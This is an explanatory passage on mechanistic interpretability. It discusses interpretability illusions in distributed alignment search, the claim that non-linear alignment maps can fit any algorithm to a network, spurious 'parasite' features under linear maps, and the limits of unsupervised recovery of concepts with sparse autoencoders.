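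Disconnected directions are common in a transformer's MLP layers. These layers expand the activation into a longer vector, apply a non-linearity and project the result back down. In GPT-2 Small, the longer vector has 3,072 dimensions and the output has 768, so a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions has no effect on the output.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a single direction for the order of the names in the indirect object task. They searched in the MLP at layer 8, which earlier work on the circuit had found unimportant, and in the residual stream after that layer. Each swapped-in value came from a prompt with the names in the other order, so the swap should make the model prefer the wrong name. The table shows how much of the logit difference the swap removed, with the share of changed answers in brackets. A reduction of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name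 on average.

| What the swap replaces | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Entire activation | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a component that later layers cannot read. Swapping the entire MLP activation even makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, the DAS direction works with or without its disconnected part. Every direction there affects some later component, so the team counted a direction as disconnected if it did not affect the queries of the three name mover heads. The DAS direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects where these heads attend.

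The illusion can persist on new inputs. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on names, objects, places and sentence templates that were absent from training. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect, which suggests that the effect depends little on what the layer has learned.

### Whether the pathway is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and argue that these swaps reveal facts about how the model's representations are arranged. They also argue that the test for illusions would reject good directions, such as h₃ in the copying network. The output responds only to changes along (0, 2, 1), and the part of the h₃ direction along that vector is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along (0, 0.4, 0.2) raises the output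 from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the full change.

This result depends on the length of the vector. A swap along a direction should use a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 raises the output all the way to 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the supposed illusion larger, but rescaling removes it. The suspicious direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the test after rescaling, because its connected part lies along the same line. A network whose output responds to only one direction therefore cannot show whether the test works.

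Their more general argument does not depend on this calculation. Ordinary inputs produce activations in only part of the space, and that part need not be perpendicular to the directions that later layers ignore. A genuine feature can therefore have a large disconnected component. An unusual activation is also not enough to identify an illusion. No input to the copying network produces (3, 2, 1), but no input produces (1, 0, 5) either, even though it results from swapping the unit that really carries the number.

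Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in the copying network are somewhat arbitrary, since rotating its hidden layer can make the suspicious direction serve as h₃. In a transformer, a similar rotation would have to mix the activations of different components, such as MLPs and the residual stream. They also consider whether the MLP contains two real subspaces that encode the order of the names and cancel each other's effects. They can't rule this out, but they find it implausible that this would happen in every MLP between two communicating heads.

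The teams also disagree about how to measure success. Wu and colleagues regard changing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering a probability from 50.5% to 50.25% can halve the logit difference without changing the answer. The actual average logit difference was far larger than in this example, at about 3.5, which makes the right name 33 times as probable as the wrong one. Removing 46.7% of that difference would lower the ratio to about 6. The model's confidence therefore changed considerably, though rarely enough to change its answer.

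Their criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction can pass this test by always producing the second fact's answer, so passing it is not evidence of a general variable.

Wu and colleagues repeated the search for the order of the names and got nearly the same result, with accuracies of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so the teams agree on where DAS finds this variable. This is reassuring for RAVEL and MIB, which intervene on the residual stream. The supervised dictionary for the indirect object task is also less vulnerable, because its vectors are averages of real activations. If a unit is zero on every input, as h₂ is, these vectors have no component along it.

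Potts, a co-author of the reply, still considers the structure mathematically real, but he concedes that it may not be relevant if no input could activate the pathway. This relevance matters most for judging an SAE, because an SAE trained on ordinary activations is unlikely to learn a direction that ordinary inputs do not use. If DAS scores well through such a direction, its score is too high to be a fair reference for the SAE.

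### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS can only rotate the activations before it swaps coordinates, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm fits every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
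2. Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough units at the right stages to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, some map makes every interchange intervention produce the output the algorithm predicts. Conditions 2 and 3 suggest why. Each input produces a distinct activation, so an unrestricted map can identify the input and assign it whatever values the algorithm would compute. After a swap, the inverse of the map can turn the new combination of values into an activation that produces the required output. The map then works like a lookup table, so a perfect score is no evidence of how the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

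Proving that a map exists does not show that training can find it, so the experiments used trained invertible neural networks as maps. One experiment repeated the object-matching task from the original DAS work. Rotations became much less accurate at the third layer, while non-linear maps stayed nearly perfect at every layer. Where the network appears to keep the variables therefore depends on the kind of map. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy even in a network with random weights.

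They also tested the indirect object task on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, intervening at the middle layer on the variable for the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached almost 100% accuracy at every model size even when the weights were random and the model could not do the task. The theorem does not cover this result, because these models fail the fifth condition. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training. Rotations came close to that accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

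In practice, however, these maps did not fit everything. No map scored much above 50% on an algorithm for the matching task that first copies the whole first object. Sutter and colleagues think this is because their non-linear map was too small. The learned map also scored poorly on the indirect object task when the test prompts contained only names absent from training. Requiring success on new entities, as RAVEL's Entity split does, is therefore an important safeguard.

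Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the rotations in Pythia are more believable, but they say they cannot justify it formally, and they do not conclude that linear maps are the right choice. Even a rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so the rotation may have learned part of the task. Potts doubts that tests on new inputs fully solve the problem, because a sufficiently powerful map could pass those too.

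*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the problem to the question of which operations on a network should count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. It adds that researchers know of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks can have such representations. If this remains true, restricting the maps to linear ones loses little. But researchers have mostly searched with linear methods, which could partly explain why they have found no exceptions. The non-linear entries in the BlackboxNLP shared task scored higher than DAS on city facts. Running the same methods on a model with random weights would help show whether the extra accuracy comes from the model or the map.

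### Linear maps that read one variable and change another

Linear maps can also find spurious features. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which a linear map can link causally unrelated features so that they behave like a variable, and reports experiments in which some did. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Let g be the subject's gender and n its number, each coded as +1 or −1, with n = −1 for singular. A linear map that is not a rotation can replace them with the coordinates g + n and g. Suppose the base and source subjects are both singular, but g = −1 in the base and g = +1 in the source.

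| | g + n | g | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Source | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Base after swapping g + n | 0 | −1 | +1 |

The swap makes the base plural because the source has a different gender. The map reads a mixture of gender and number but writes only to number. A rotation always writes along the direction it reads, so swapping (g + n)/√2 would have changed both gender and number by 1, to zero.

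SAEs also read and write along separate directions, set by the encoder and the decoder. Their training does not reward them for changing the model's answers, but a mask trained on the effects of swaps could favour latents that happen to do this. SAE latents and supervised features should therefore undergo the same checks.

However, *Parasite Features* also finds that rotations fail to recover meaningful representations in tasks that need more flexible maps. It recommends trying such maps when simple ones fail, and then checking carefully for spurious pathways.

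### What training without labels leaves open

Unsupervised methods depend on assumptions too. In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that unsupervised learning cannot in general recover the separate factors behind a dataset without further assumptions about the data or the method. Goyal and colleagues describe the problem as having infinitely many correct solutions.

The problem is easy to see with two independent variables, a and b, that both follow the standard normal distribution. Define

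a′ = (a + b)/√2

b′ = (a − b)/√2

The new variables a′ and b′ are also independent and standard normal. They describe the data exactly as well as a and b do, so we cannot tell which pair is the true one by collecting more data. However, changing a′ alone changes both a and b.

This result does not directly rule out success for SAEs, because they assume that features are linear directions and that few are active at a time. A mixture of sparse variables is usually less sparse than the variables themselves, so the sparsity penalty can often distinguish the two, but only if the model fits these assumptions.

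In the two-neuron model of cities, the sparsity penalty favours latents for combinations such as "European capital". If all four combinations of continent and capital status were equally common and we looked for independent variables instead of sparse ones, we would choose continent and capital status. The values of the two neurons are not independent, since one is always zero when the other is not. The same four activations therefore lead to different dictionaries depending on whether we assume sparsity or independence. We have to intervene on the model to find out which dictionary is more useful for changing one variable.

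Even when the assumption is true, training may not find the right features, as the artificial data with 3,200 known directions showed.

Other methods add different information. Sparse shift autoencoders use pairs of texts that differ in only some concepts. Goyal and colleagues use differences in the model's behaviour. In their example, a model predicts from a short biography whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It predicts yes for high-income occupations and no for low-income ones, but for middle-income occupations its prediction depends on gender. This gives four classes of behaviour, which depend on two concepts, occupation and gender.

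Goyal and colleagues' method makes two assumptions about the concepts, z. The first is that the probability of behaviour class c is proportional to exp(w(c) · z), where w(c) is a vector of weights for that class. This narrows down the concepts but still allows linear mixtures of them, because a change in the weights can compensate for the mixing. The second is that each concept by itself separates some pair of classes. For example, changing only gender moves a person between the two middle-income classes. During training, the method looks for pairs of examples from different classes whose representations differ in a single coordinate. Goyal and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, an ideal solution recovers the concepts apart from their order and scale.

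On artificial data with two concepts and a linear mixture, the learned coordinates had a mean correlation of 0.99 with the true concepts, compared with 0.76 for a plain autoencoder. With three concepts and a complicated non-linear mixture, the correlation was 0.89, slightly above the best baseline's 0.86. However, the learned coordinates mixed the concepts much less, with a disentanglement score of 0.89 compared with 0.54.

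These data satisfied the second assumption by design, but Goyal and colleagues could not verify it in a case study of why language models refuse requests. The method also needs the model's behaviour sorted into classes, so it relies on some information about the outputs, though not on labels for the concepts. It can recover only concepts that affect the chosen behaviour, whereas an SAE is meant to describe everything in the activation.

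Potts criticizes sparse coding in general for lacking a unique solution. The usual penalty is the same for one latent with the value 1 as for two latents with the same direction, each with the value 0.5. Stricter sparsity can make latents look easier to interpret but also makes the reconstruction less faithful to the model.

Potts also criticises DAS. Researchers often run it at many layers and tokens, and the more places they search, the more likely they are to find a spurious result. The method also needs closely matched pairs of prompts, and choosing only neat pairs can favour the hypothesis under test. He considers tests on new cases the best protection, because the structure that DAS finds in random networks does not generalise meaningfully. However, an experimenter who trains on every relevant example of a variable has the most complete evidence for it but no new cases left to test.
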